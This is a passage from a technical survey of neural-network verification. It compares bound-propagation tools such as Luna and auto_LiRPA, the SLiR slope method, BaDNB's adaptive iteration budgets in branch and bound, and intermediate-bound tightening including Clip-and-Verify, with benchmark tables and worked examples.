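LeCates and Wu ran both tools on 11 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 iterations, an initial step size of 0.5 and a limit of 300 seconds. They left all other settings at each tool's defaults. The width in the table is the upper bound minus the lower bound, averaged over a network's outputs, so smaller is better. The CPU tests used 40 cores, and the GPU tests added an Nvidia A100. In each pair, Luna's result comes first.

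| Benchmark | Width on CPU | Seconds on CPU | Finished on CPU | Seconds on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 867.42 / 882.90 | 1.41 / 6.19 | 184 / 184 | 3.94 / 13.06 |
| Cersyve | 4.27 / 4.38 | 1.23 / 6.77 | 12 / 12 | 3.79 / 13.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.63 / 4.62 | 44.88 / 136.59 | 170 / 100 | 13.32 / 25.37 |
| Collins RUL | 35.80 / 35.98 | 3.57 / 5.78 | 62 / 62 | 2.45 / 9.33 |
| CORA | 12,073.43 / 12,067.97 | 8.37 / 9.53 | 60 / 60 | 5.25 / 11.93 |
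| LinearizeNN | 43.44 / 48.53 | 2.96 / 6.59 | 60 / 60 | 4.95 / 11.92 |
| MalBeWare | 5.42 / 5.42 | 4.26 / 5.30 | 150 / 150 | 2.80 / 7.70 |
| Metaroom | 0.16 / 0.16 | 1.68 / 5.30 | 100 / 95 | 3.11 / 9.07 |
| SafeNLP | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.47 / 5.10 | 1,046 / 1,046 | 2.27 / 8.38 |
| SAT ReLU | 58.99 / 58.99 | 0.51 / 5.13 | 98 / 98 | 2.67 / 8.92 |
| TLL | 207.98 / 213.18 | 18.63 / 45.03 | 32 / 20 | 14.45 / 21.22 |

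On the CPU, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmarks and equal on four. They were 0.22% looser on CIFAR-100 and 0.05% looser on CORA. The largest difference was on LinearizeNN, where Luna's intervals were about 10% narrower.

The fixed intermediate bounds in auto_LiRPA's default settings may explain some of Luna's advantage. The comparison can't confirm this because it tests complete tools, without switching off Luna's design choices one at a time.

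On ACAS Xu, the two tools' bounds were nearly identical when the intervals were wide but differed more when the width was below about 1. Most of these narrow intervals belong to two properties about close encounters between aircraft, where the correct advice has to beat the alternatives by a small margin. LeCates and Wu explain that the loss for these properties is almost flat near the optimum, so small differences in how the tools order operations or add up gradients lead them to different local optima. A small difference in the bound is also more likely to decide the result on these properties.

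The step size adds to this sensitivity. With auto_LiRPA's default decay, the step size is still about 0.34 at the twentieth step, or a third of a slope's range. A run that ends there may not have settled, so its result depends partly on which slopes it passed through.

Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 analyses on the CPU, compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. An analysis counts as finished if the tool returned bounds within 300 seconds, even if its verdict was "unknown". Of the 87 extra analyses, 70 were on CIFAR-100, where auto_LiRPA ran out of time on every instance of the larger network.

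On the GPU, both tools finished every instance. Luna's average bounds were tighter on six benchmarks, equal on four and looser only on CORA. The average width on Metaroom rose from 0.16 on the CPU to 12.78 for Luna and 13.17 for auto_LiRPA. The CPU averages left out the five instances that auto_LiRPA didn't finish, and these would need an average width of about 250 to account for the rise. A few very loose bounds can therefore dominate an average, and tightening them from 250 to 240 would probably not verify anything.

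### How much of the speed comes from startup

LeCates and Wu measured startup time separately, on two tiny networks that take almost no time to analyse. Luna took 0.53 seconds. auto_LiRPA took about 4.8 seconds, mostly to load Python and the PyTorch library. On SafeNLP and SAT ReLU, this 4.3-second difference accounts for nearly all of Luna's advantage on the CPU.

After subtracting startup times, Luna is no longer faster than auto_LiRPA on some benchmarks. Luna takes about 3.7 seconds and auto_LiRPA 0.5 on MalBeWare, and 7.8 and 4.7 seconds on CORA. These are rough estimates, since Luna's average total on SafeNLP is below its measured startup time. Luna is still clearly faster on the two slowest benchmarks, taking about 44 seconds compared with 132 on CIFAR-100, and 18 compared with 40 on TLL.

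The GPU times follow a similar pattern. On 10 of the 11 benchmarks, Luna was 5 to 9 seconds faster, whether its own run took 2 seconds or 14. This nearly constant difference suggests that Luna saves a fixed amount of time per run rather than completing each iteration faster. The saving matters to someone who restarts the program for each property, but much less in branch and bound, where one process may bound thousands of subproblems.

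Implementation also affects speed after startup. Luna treats every output property as an extra layer of the network, while auto_LiRPA has special routines for common types of property. LeCates and Wu think these routines explain why auto_LiRPA was faster on some Collins RUL instances.

### Lines that shift to stay valid

The simple rule for ReLU slopes doesn't apply to other activation functions. GELU, Swish and Mish, for example, are smooth curves that dip below zero before they rise. For these, α-CROWN needs either lines designed by hand for each function or a decomposition into simpler operations. Decomposition can loosen the bounds, because each operation needs its own relaxation.

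SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, lets the optimizer choose a slope m and then shifts the line until it is valid. For an upper line on the interval [l, u], the offset is

b(m) = maximum over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx

so mx + b(m) is never below f. A lower line uses the minimum instead. The optimizer can therefore try any slope.

For example, take f(x) = tanh(x) between −1 and 1 with m = 0.5. The largest value of f(x) − 0.5x must be at an end of the interval or where the curve has slope 0.5, which is at x = ±0.88. Of these four points, x = 0.88 gives the largest value, 0.266, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.266.

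Sigmoid, tanh and some other functions have a formula for these points. For the rest, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments before the optimization starts, using a limit on how steep the function can be to place each segment safely. Computing an offset then only requires checking the ends of the segments, which is fast enough to do for every neuron at every step.

However, many valid lines are useless. For tanh on the same interval, an upper line with slope 1 needs an offset of 0.238 and reaches 1.24 at x = 1, where the function is 0.76. A line with slope 0.82 through the same left endpoint is also valid and reaches 0.87. It is lower everywhere else, so there is never a reason to choose the steeper line.

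SLiR excludes such slopes using the upper convex hull, which is the lowest concave curve that stays above the function. Only slopes found on this hull are worth trying, and for tanh on [−1, 1] they range from about 0.42 to 0.82. For lower lines, SLiR uses the lower hull in the same way. For an unstable ReLU, the lower hull gives the usual range from 0 to 1.

The useful range can be very narrow. In one example, for an activation function called LogLog, it runs from 0.0571 to 0.1248, so a step of 0.05 in the slope would cross about three quarters of it. SLiR therefore optimizes a number θ that can take any value and converts it into a slope:

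m = m_min + (m_max − m_min) · sigmoid(θ)

Near the middle of the range, increasing θ by 0.05 moves the slope by about 1.25% of the range, however wide the range is.

With this conversion, slopes change slowly near the ends of the range, where the sigmoid is almost flat. If each step moves θ by 0.05, then 20 steps can take a slope from the middle of its range to about 73% of the way across, but a slope that starts near one end will hardly move, so a good starting slope is important.

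### A better start can be worth more than 20 steps

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR inside auto_LiRPA on 100 images per network, using four CPU cores. Before the main optimization, SLiR takes 100 gradient steps to minimize the area between each neuron's two lines, separately for each neuron and without passes through the network. The main optimization then takes 20 steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper, with a learning rate of 0.05.

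The table shows the number of verified images and the total time for networks trained on MNIST. The last column gives the limit from a PGD attack.

| Activation | α-CROWN, start | α-CROWN, 20 steps | SLiR, start | SLiR, 20 steps | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 1 (8 s) | 3 (4,868 s) | 18 (958 s) | 25 (6,808 s) | 88 |
| GELU | 64 (7 s) | 70 (3,488 s) | 72 (647 s) | 75 (5,794 s) | 92 |
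| LiSHT | 0 (9 s) | 9 (3,625 s) | 81 (950 s) | 86 (6,940 s) | 95 |
| LogLog | failed | failed | 23 (308 s) | 32 (4,844 s) | 85 |
| Mish | 0 (45 s) | 6 (16,172 s) | 63 (857 s) | 66 (6,213 s) | 92 |
| Swish | 34 (10 s) | 47 (3,959 s) | 76 (567 s) | 76 (5,860 s) | 86 |

SLiR's starting lines verified more images in less time than α-CROWN did after 20 steps. GELU gives the fairest comparison because α-CROWN has hand-made lines for it. On GELU, SLiR's starting lines verified 72 images in 647 seconds, while α-CROWN verified 70 in 3,488 seconds. The gap is much wider for LiSHT and Mish, where α-CROWN must split the function into parts.

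On the five activation functions that both methods could handle, α-CROWN verified 36 more images with optimization and SLiR verified 18 more. But before optimization, α-CROWN had verified only 99 of the 500 images, compared with 310 for SLiR. A large gain from optimization may mean that the starting bounds were poor.

When both methods have suitable lines, 20 steps can make up for a worse start. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, the number of verified images rose from 27 to 33 for α-CROWN and from 29 to 33 for SLiR with the exact formula. On a tanh network of the same size, it rose from 10 to 20 for α-CROWN and from 16 to 21 for SLiR. α-CROWN was also faster, taking 3,185 and 3,579 seconds on the two networks, compared with nearly 5,000 on each for SLiR.

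SLiR's own steps took a long time for what they achieved. Across all six MNIST networks, they increased the number of verified images by 27 and added about 32,000 seconds, or 20 minutes per extra image. On six CIFAR-10 networks, they raised the number of verified images from 103 to 108 and added about 29 hours. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the CIFAR-10 networks had narrower input intervals, which left less room to improve the slopes. Checking the starting bound first would save some of this time. On the GELU network for MNIST, at most 28 of the 100 images would need any optimization.

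### The same 20 steps with different parameters

Kern and colleagues also repeated the MNIST experiment with parts of SLiR changed. One version optimized the slopes directly instead of using θ. Another allowed every slope that occurs on the curve itself, a wider range than the convex hull gives. Each cell shows the number of verified images before and after the 20 steps. The times come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.

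| Activation | SLiR | Direct slopes | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 18 → 25 | 18 → 22 | 18 → 22 |
| GELU | 72 → 75 | 72 → 74 | 72 → 74 |
| LiSHT | 81 → 86 | 81 → 86 | 74 → 79 |
| LogLog | 23 → 32 | 23 → 24 | 23 → 25 |
| Mish | 63 → 66 | 63 → 64 | 63 → 64 |
| Swish | 76 → 76 | 76 → 76 | 76 → 76 |
| Total | 333 → 360 | 333 → 346 | 326 → 340 |
| Total time | 31,594 s | 37,190 s | 22,240 s |

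With direct slopes, the runs started from the same 333 verified images, but the 20 steps added only 13 instead of 27. More than half of the difference came from LogLog, which is consistent with the narrow slope range in the earlier example.

Part of this difference may come from the learning rate. The rate of 0.05 applies to the slope in one version and to θ in the other, so the same setting produces steps of very different sizes. Optimizing the slope directly might work better with smaller steps. In a plot for one CIFAR-10 network, direct optimization remained highly sensitive to the learning rate even within the convex-hull range, while the version with θ improved steadily at higher rates too.

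On LiSHT, the wider range started seven images behind the full method, and the 20 steps added five images in both cases. On LogLog, both versions started at 23 images, but the wider range gained two instead of nine.

The wider range also saved time, because SLiR did not have to compute a convex hull for every neuron at every step. This version could have run about 30 steps in the time the full method took for 20. The experiment therefore shows which version does better for the same number of steps, but not which would verify more images in the same time.

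## BaDNB: changing the iteration budget during branch and bound

Luna and SLiR each ran the same number of iterations on every problem. During branch and bound, if a subproblem's bound is still negative, the verifier can use its time either to run more iterations on the bound or to split the subproblem in two. BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), the verifier that De Palma and colleagues built around the proximal solver, starts with few iterations per subproblem and raises the number as splits become less useful.

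### Another step or another split

More steps can close only the optimization gap. A split changes the relaxation, so it can also raise the LP value, but it leaves two subproblems to bound instead of one.

Splits give diminishing returns, just as steps do. In the three-neuron example with b = 0.7, splitting on the third neuron raises the LP value from −0.05 to the exact value, 0.2, so a second split can't raise it further. The decline is more gradual on a real network. A verifier usually splits first on the neuron it expects to help most, so later splits tend to help less. De Palma and colleagues argue that at some depth it becomes better to spend the time on tighter bounds than on more splits.

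The simplest way to choose a budget is to plot the bound of the original problem against the number of iterations and stop near the bend in the curve. This accounts for the diminishing returns from more iterations, but not for the effect of splits.

### Loose, optimized and exact bounds in the same search

To find out how tight the bounds should be, De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with five different bounding methods. They used the OVAL dataset, which has 100 true properties for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks, and allowed one hour per property. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties left undecided:

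| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter, single pass | 2,418 s; 725,628; 66% | 3,043 s; 736,415; 84% | 2,055 s; 382,353; 53% |
| DSG+, 260 iterations | 813 s; 135,686; 20% | 639 s; 73,592; 13% | 257 s; 21,929; 4% |
| Supergradient, 160 iterations | 776 s; 147,347; 19% | 562 s; 74,274; 12% | 229 s; 14,851; 3% |
| Proximal, 100 iterations | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |
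| Gurobi, solved to optimality | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |

The dual solvers were fastest on all three networks. On Base, the single-pass bounds were so loose that the search went through about 726,000 subproblems on average and still left two thirds of the properties undecided. Gurobi's exact LP values cut the number to about 7,000, but each subproblem took roughly 193 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 milliseconds for the proximal solver. The subproblem counts are underestimates for every method that ran out of time, because the search was stopped after an hour.

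On Base, the search with Gurobi needed one twenty-fourth as many subproblems as the search with the proximal solver but took 67% longer. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor guide to the total time spent on bounding here, although *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that it is often a good one.

The single-pass bounds also saved proportionally less time inside branch and bound than in the test without splitting. In that test, the dual solvers took about 1,000 times as long as CROWN. Inside branch and bound on Base, the proximal solver took only about 1.5 times as long per subproblem as the single-pass bounds. This is probably because BaBSR recomputes intermediate bounds after every split, which can require thousands of bound computations regardless of which method bounds the output. When each subproblem already takes that much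 work, 100 iterations on the output add relatively little time.

The hardware was again unequal, with Gurobi running on six CPU cores and the other methods on a Titan Xp graphics processor. In the 2020 version of the test, Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi a single core, and the search was 3.3 to 7.8 times as fast with the proximal solver as with Gurobi. When Gurobi had six cores, the search was 1.7 to 3.8 times as fast with the proximal solver. The set of properties also changed, so the extra cores may not explain the whole difference.

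The differences between the three dual solvers are small, especially on Base. Each undecided property counts as 3,600 seconds, which adds 36 seconds to the average over 100 properties. On Base, DSG+ left one more property undecided than the supergradient solver, and this accounts for the entire difference between their averages.

The dataset is somewhat biased toward tight bounds, because its creators adjusted the size of the pixel changes until each property was difficult for BaBSR. This removed the easy properties that a single pass might have proved.

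### Starting from the parent's multipliers

A split changes only one neuron, so the multipliers from the subproblem before the split (the parent) are a good starting point for the two resulting subproblems (its children). In the OVAL test, the dual solvers started from CROWN's multipliers on the original problem and from the parent's multipliers on every other subproblem.

With the decomposition dual, a child that starts from its parent's final multipliers gets a first bound at least as good as the parent's last one, as long as the intermediate bounds are no looser. For example, if the split fixes a neuron as on, the neuron's triangle shrinks to the edge between (0, 0) and (u, u). The solver then minimizes the same function over a smaller set, so the minimum can't fall.

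Slopes can pass from parent to child in the same way. In the three-neuron example with b = 0.7, seven steps on the whole problem lead to slopes of 1 and 0.3 and a bound of −0.1. The table compares the two ways of starting after a split on the third neuron, again with steps of 0.1:

| Third neuron | First bound, parent's slopes | Steps to a positive bound | First bound, CROWN's slopes | Steps to a positive bound |
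|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | −0.1 | 2 | −0.8 | 9 |
| Off | 0.0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Starting from the parent's slopes reduces the total from nine steps to three, although they are the worse start for one of the children. A verifier could avoid the worse start by evaluating both starting points and keeping the better one, which takes one extra pass.

On a real network, the benefit grows with each split. At 100 iterations per subproblem, a subproblem ten splits down starts from multipliers that have already had 1,000 iterations, while a single-pass method starts again from its fixed rule every time. De Palma and colleagues say this is why single-pass bounds did so much worse inside branch and bound than in the test without splitting.

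Inside branch and bound, the supergradient solver took smaller steps because the parent's multipliers already gave it a good starting point. Without splitting, its step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. Inside branch and bound, it fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, so with Adam each multiplier could move by about 0.09 over 160 iterations. The original schedule could have moved a multiplier that far from the parent's value in the first ten iterations.

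De Palma and colleagues also kept the proximal solver's outer step size, 1/η, at 0.01 throughout branch and bound, whereas it had started at 0.1 in the test without splitting. They turned off momentum as well.

### When BaDNB raises the budget

BaDNB has a list of iteration budgets and starts with the smallest. To decide when to move to the next one, it estimates how much a split improves the bound and how much the larger budget would.

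For splits, it keeps a moving average along each branch of the search:

i(p) = w · (bound of p − bound of its parent) + (1 − w) · i(parent)

Here p is a subproblem and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A larger w gives more influence to the latest split.

For steps, BaDNB bounds one test subproblem with the different budgets. Let Δ be the improvement from the current budget to the next, and let t_now and t_next be the times that the two budgets take. BaDNB moves to the next budget when

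i(p_min) < Δ · t_now / t_next

where p_min is the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch. Dividing both sides by t_now gives i/t_now < Δ/t_next, so the rule compares two rates of improvement per second.

The test subproblem is the first that the search reaches at a depth of four splits. De Palma and colleagues chose it to capture the effect of splitting. Testing on the original problem would probably overstate the benefit of the larger budget, because optimization there starts from CROWN's multipliers and the bound has more room to improve.

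The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 iterations take 2 milliseconds and give the test subproblem a bound of −0.62, while 200 iterations take 4 milliseconds and give −0.50. Then Δ is 0.12, and BaDNB will switch when the average improvement per split falls below

0.12 · 2/4 = 0.06

Suppose w is 0.5 and the parent's average is 0.10. If the latest split raises the bound by 0.04, from −0.75 to −0.71, the new average is 0.5 · 0.04 + 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.07, and BaDNB stays at 100 iterations. If the next split raises the bound by 0.03, the average falls to 0.05 and BaDNB switches to 200.

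Suppose a budget of 400 iterations would take 8 milliseconds and improve the test bound by another 0.04. The next threshold is then 0.02, so BaDNB won't raise the budget again until splits become much less useful.

The new budget applies to the whole batch, because the graphics processor bounds hundreds of subproblems together. An easy subproblem therefore gets as many iterations as a hard one. The published rule also never lowers the budget.

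The rule ignores the fact that a split creates two subproblems. The tree-size rule that De Palma and colleagues use to switch to Active Set does take this into account. Applied to iteration budgets, it would switch when

2^(Δ/i) > t_next / t_now

In the invented example, this happens once i falls below 0.12, which is twice BaDNB's threshold. If the larger budget took eight times as long, the tree-size rule would require Δ to be more than three times i, and BaDNB's rule would require it to be more than eight times i.

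BaDNB's conservative switching rule may be partly justified. Because children start from their parents' multipliers, the bounds from a small budget catch up with those from a larger one over several levels of splits. Some of the improvement Δ would therefore have come without the switch.

### Fixed and adaptive budgets compared

De Palma and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed number of proximal iterations and, according to their description, changed nothing else. Both versions used the same rule for choosing splits, computed intermediate bounds only for the original problem, and ran on the same type of graphics processor.

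| Network | Budget | Average time | Subproblems | Undecided | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fixed | 329.5 s | 97,219 | 7% | 3.4 ms |
| Base | Adaptive | 309.3 s | 38,497 | 7% | 8.0 ms |
| Wide | Fixed | 230.3 s | 43,953 | 6% | 5.2 ms |
| Wide | Adaptive | 165.5 s | 11,259 | 4% | 14.7 ms |
| Deep | Fixed | 11.4 s | 534 | 0% | 21.4 ms |
| Deep | Adaptive | 10.5 s | 369 | 0% | 28.5 ms |

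The adaptive version spent more time on each subproblem and needed far fewer of them. On Base, it cut the number of subproblems by 60% but the average time by only 6%.

The seven undecided properties add 252 seconds to both averages on Base, which makes the relative gain look smaller. The average for the 93 solved properties fell from about 83 seconds to 62, a reduction of 26%.

De Palma and colleagues report a 40% reduction in average time on Wide, but their tables give 28%. The higher figure is close to the reverse comparison, in which the fixed version took 39% longer than the adaptive one.

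Most or all of the gain on Wide may come from two properties. The adaptive version left four properties undecided instead of six, and each extra solved property can lower the average time by up to 36 seconds. If the two took about 12 minutes together, they account for the whole gain, and the other properties took as long as before overall. If the two took less time than that, the others took longer overall.

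The reduction on Deep is 8%, or less than a second. De Palma and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so this reduction could be noise.

Some settings that might affect the comparison are also missing: the batch size for these runs, the budgets that BaDNB could choose from, and the weight w. Batch sizes ranged from 100 to 1,600 subproblems across the experiments, and a different batch size would change both the time per subproblem and the order of the search.

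The experiment also tested only one fixed budget. The times per subproblem suggest that the adaptive version often used a much larger budget, so a larger fixed budget might have done just as well. Separating the benefit of adapting the budget from the benefit of taking more steps would require comparing BaDNB with the best fixed budget for each network.

In the Active Set experiments, running 100 iterations on every subproblem gave average times of 422, 170 and 227 seconds on Base, Wide and Deep. Adaptive bounding, which used the faster Big-M bounds until the tree-size rule triggered Active Set, reduced these to 415, 163 and 200 seconds, or by 2%, 4% and 12%. The share of undecided properties stayed the same on every network.

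Choosing better splits saved more time than adapting the budget. BaDNB chooses splits with Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which scores all the neurons in one backward pass and then computes quick bounds for the best candidates in each layer. It picks the split for which the lower of the two children's bounds is highest. With the same proximal solver, replacing BaBSR's scoring rule with FSB cut the average time from 823 to 546 seconds on Base, from 524 to 247 on Wide and from 234 to 32 on Deep.

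### What later verifiers adapt

OVAL, the Oxford group's later verification software, can switch between bounding methods of different tightness during a search. Its entry in the 2021 competition switched between β-CROWN and Active Set, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Switching methods changes the relaxation as well as the amount of computation.

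Other work adapts different parts of the search. ABONN, the verifier in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), orders subproblems partly by how likely each is to contain a counterexample. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as the standard way to choose splits in recent work, and studies a method that uses more computation for each choice by simulating possible splits. The method in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, 2025) predicts which runs will time out and ends them early.

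BaDNB gives later subproblems more iterations when splitting no longer helps much. α,β-CROWN instead uses a fixed iteration limit per subproblem, such as 10 in the ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks reproduces, and its stopping rules can only shorten a bound computation.

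## Choosing which intermediate neurons to tighten

BaDNB varies how long it optimizes the output bound, but it computes the intermediate bounds only once, for the original problem. Each split could tighten many of them, which would raise the LP value and so the highest output bound that later iterations can reach. α-CROWN can tighten intermediate bounds with gradient steps on the slopes, but doing this for every neuron in every subproblem takes too long. In practice, a verifier either keeps the bounds from the first pass or picks a few neurons to tighten.

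### Two bounds for every neuron

The Base network has 3,172 hidden neurons, so a verifier may compute 6,344 bounds, two per neuron, before it bounds the margin. Deep networks can have millions of neurons, according to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) cautions that solving two linear programs per neuron scales badly. Mixed-integer programs would give even tighter intervals, but according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), solving them quickly takes more time than it saves later.

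Branch and bound multiplies this work because a split in the first layer can change every interval in the later layers. Base has 1,124 neurons in those layers, so one split can require 2,248 new bounds. On Deep, one split can require 9,416.

The amount of work depends on which layer the verifier splits. De Palma and colleagues tried a scoring rule that reduced the average number of subproblems on Deep from 15,443 to 13,573. But the average time rose from 234 to 256 seconds, because the rule tended to split earlier layers, which triggered more recomputation.

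### How a narrower interval helps

The triangle of an unstable neuron has a base of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. Moving either end of the interval towards zero shrinks the triangle in proportion. The last column of the table gives the largest output that the triangle allows when the input is 0, where the real output is 0:

| Interval | Area | Largest output at input 0 |
|---|---|---|
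| [−1, 2] | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [−0.25, 2] | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| [0, 2] | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the neuron is stable and the triangle collapses to a line. The verifier in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) then switches to the exact linear form and stores the proof that the neuron is stable.

The benefit can spread to later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives this neuron's output minus 1.2. With the interval [−1, 2], the second neuron's input lies between −1.2 and 0.8, so it is unstable. If the verifier lowers the first neuron's upper bound from 2 to 1, the second neuron's input can't exceed −0.2, so it is always off even though the verifier didn't tighten it directly. This is a reason to tighten the early layers first.

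Stable neurons also make the search smaller. Making ten more neurons stable divides the maximum number of on/off combinations by 1,024. Real searches visit only a small fraction of these combinations, so the actual reduction may be much smaller.

### When a verifier can skip stable neurons

Backward substitution through a stable ReLU doesn't use the ends of its interval, so tightening them can't improve the bound on the margin.

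*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this fact in a procedure called progressive bounds tightening. The procedure computes coarse intervals for all neurons and uses slower methods only where a tighter bound could still improve the problem formulation. Luna similarly starts with interval arithmetic and runs CROWN only on the neurons that are still unstable.

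LeCates and Wu justify this by saying that a stable neuron's interval is already as tight as CROWN would make it, which isn't always true. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a later neuron receives 2 plus the first output minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 3], while CROWN cancels the two x terms and gives exactly 2. The shortcut is still harmless in bound propagation, because the later neuron is always on with either interval.

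Tightening the interval on a stable neuron can improve the bound from a dual solver, because the decomposition dual still minimizes over that interval when it evaluates the current multipliers. For example, if the multipliers give the neuron's input a coefficient of 0.1, the interval [1, 3] contributes 0.1 to the bound, whereas the exact value of 2 would contribute 0.2. This coefficient is zero at CROWN's multipliers, so tightening helps only once the optimizer has moved away from them.

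The shortcut also depends on the activation function. Tanh and sigmoid are curved everywhere, so narrowing a neuron's interval generally allows closer linear bounds, however narrow the interval already is.

### Recomputing after every split, or only once

De Palma and colleagues tested three ways of computing intermediate bounds on the OVAL dataset, with the proximal solver and FSB in every run. They recomputed the bounds after every split with interval arithmetic, did the same with CROWN, or ran CROWN on the original problem only. In each case, they used Wong and Kolter's bounds for any layer where those were better. The cells show average time, average number of subproblems and the share of properties left undecided. The last column is the fixed-budget run from the comparison with BaDNB:

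| Network | Interval arithmetic, every split | CROWN, every split | CROWN, original problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 527 s; 94,959; 11% | 385 s; 56,824; 7% | 329 s; 97,219; 7% |
| Wide | 246 s; 21,429; 6% | 248 s; 15,750; 6% | 230 s; 43,953; 6% |
| Deep | 31 s; 1,704; 0% | 18 s; 490; 0% | 11 s; 534; 0% |

Computing the bounds only once was fastest on all three networks. Compared with running CROWN after every split, it reduced the average time by 14% on Base, 7% on Wide and 36% on Deep, without leaving more properties undecided. It increased the number of subproblems by 71% on Base and almost tripled it on Wide, but each subproblem took much less time (3.4 milliseconds instead of 6.8 on Base).

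Each undecided property counts as an hour, which distorts both comparisons. Without these properties, the average falls from about 143 to 83 seconds on Base and from 34 to 15 seconds on Wide, so the speedup is larger than it appears in the table.

They also inflate the subproblem counts, because a faster method gets through more subproblems before the one-hour limit. If solved and undecided properties took the same time per subproblem, the solved ones needed only about 17% more subproblems on Base and 33% more on Wide. These increases are closer to the 9% on Deep, where the verifier solved every property. The looser intervals therefore seem to have done less harm than the totals imply.

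The experiment compared updating all the affected neurons with updating none. De Palma and colleagues expected further gains from using their dual solvers selectively on intermediate bounds, but didn't test this.

### Reusing the linear bounds

*Clip-and-Verify* keeps the linear functions that CROWN finds as lower and upper bounds on each hidden neuron, and reuses them after a split. Verifiers usually keep only the minimum of the lower bound and the maximum of the upper bound.

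Suppose a split fixes a neuron as off, so that its input z is at most zero. CROWN's lower function a·x + c never exceeds z, so every input x in this subproblem must satisfy

a·x + c ≤ 0

If the neuron is on, the upper function gives a similar condition. These conditions exclude part of the input region, and the verifier gets them without any new propagation. If no point in the region satisfies them, the subproblem is empty and needs no further work.

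When the verifier splits the input region instead of neurons, it can use the linear lower bound on the margin. The property holds wherever this bound is positive, so the verifier only needs to check the rest of the region.

The method uses these conditions in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to fit them, then evaluates all the stored functions over the smaller box. Complete clipping takes one neuron at a time and finds the best bound on its stored function over the part of the box that satisfies the conditions.

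*Clip-and-Verify* reports that, for a network with the same layer sizes as Wide, a full new propagation takes up to 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. The verifier of De Palma and colleagues averaged about 16 milliseconds per subproblem on Wide even with full recomputation, so the ratio between the two *Clip-and-Verify* times is probably more informative than the times themselves.

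### A worked example

An example in the paper has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, between −2 and 22

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, between −13 and 5

The margin is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the property requires it to be at least zero. In the subproblem where the first neuron is off, the margin is −ReLU(z₂). The stored interval allows z₂ to reach 5, so the bound is −5.

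The split requires x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box, z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.71. The second neuron is therefore also off and the margin is exactly zero, so relaxed clipping verifies the subproblem.

Complete clipping gives a slightly tighter result. For any multiplier β ≥ 0,

z₂ ≤ z₂ − βz₁

because z₁ is at most zero here. The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum over the original box has a simple formula. The maximum is 5 at β = 0, about 1.86 at β = 1/7, −3 at β = 5 and −1 at β = 6. The best bound is −3, and it is exact.

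This search needs no step size. The maximum is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where an input's coefficient passes through zero, here at β = 1/7 and β = 5. The algorithm sorts these points and stops where the slope changes sign. Its running time grows as n log n for n inputs.

When there are several conditions, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers one at a time in a single pass. The result is always valid but may not be optimal. The order of the conditions makes little difference. On one ACAS Xu instance, handling the conditions closest to the centre of the box first further improved only 4% of the tightened bounds, half of them by 0.03% or less.

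The paper's calculation reaches only −2 with relaxed clipping, because it fixes the slopes at 1 and doesn't set the first neuron's output to zero after the split. The example covers only one branch. In the other, the input (2, 1) gives a margin of −1, so the property is false for the whole region.

### Compared with a linear-programming solver

The α,β-CROWN team also solved the clipping problems with Gurobi on the same ACAS Xu instance. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, with an average error of 0.00085. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds when limited to ten simplex iterations, with an error of 0.0007. Most of that time went into setting up each problem, so limiting Gurobi to one iteration saved only 0.4 seconds, and it raised the error to 0.4.

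The gradient-based solver PDLP did worse under short limits, returning no valid bound in 81% of cases after one iteration and in 38% after 20. It suits single huge linear programs, whereas clipping involves millions of small ones.

### Fewer subproblems, but not always less time

The next table covers three competition benchmarks on which the verifier splits the input region. It gives the total time and the number of subproblems for α,β-CROWN without clipping, with relaxed clipping after each split, and with complete clipping added:

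| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 115 s; 142.3 million | 98 s; 66.4 million | 84 s; 5.3 million |
| ACAS Xu | 281 s; 7.2 million | 150 s; 2.6 million | 169 s; 1.5 million |
| NN4Sys | 1,581 s; 4.4 million | 1,166 s; 2.3 million | 2,846 s; 2.1 million |

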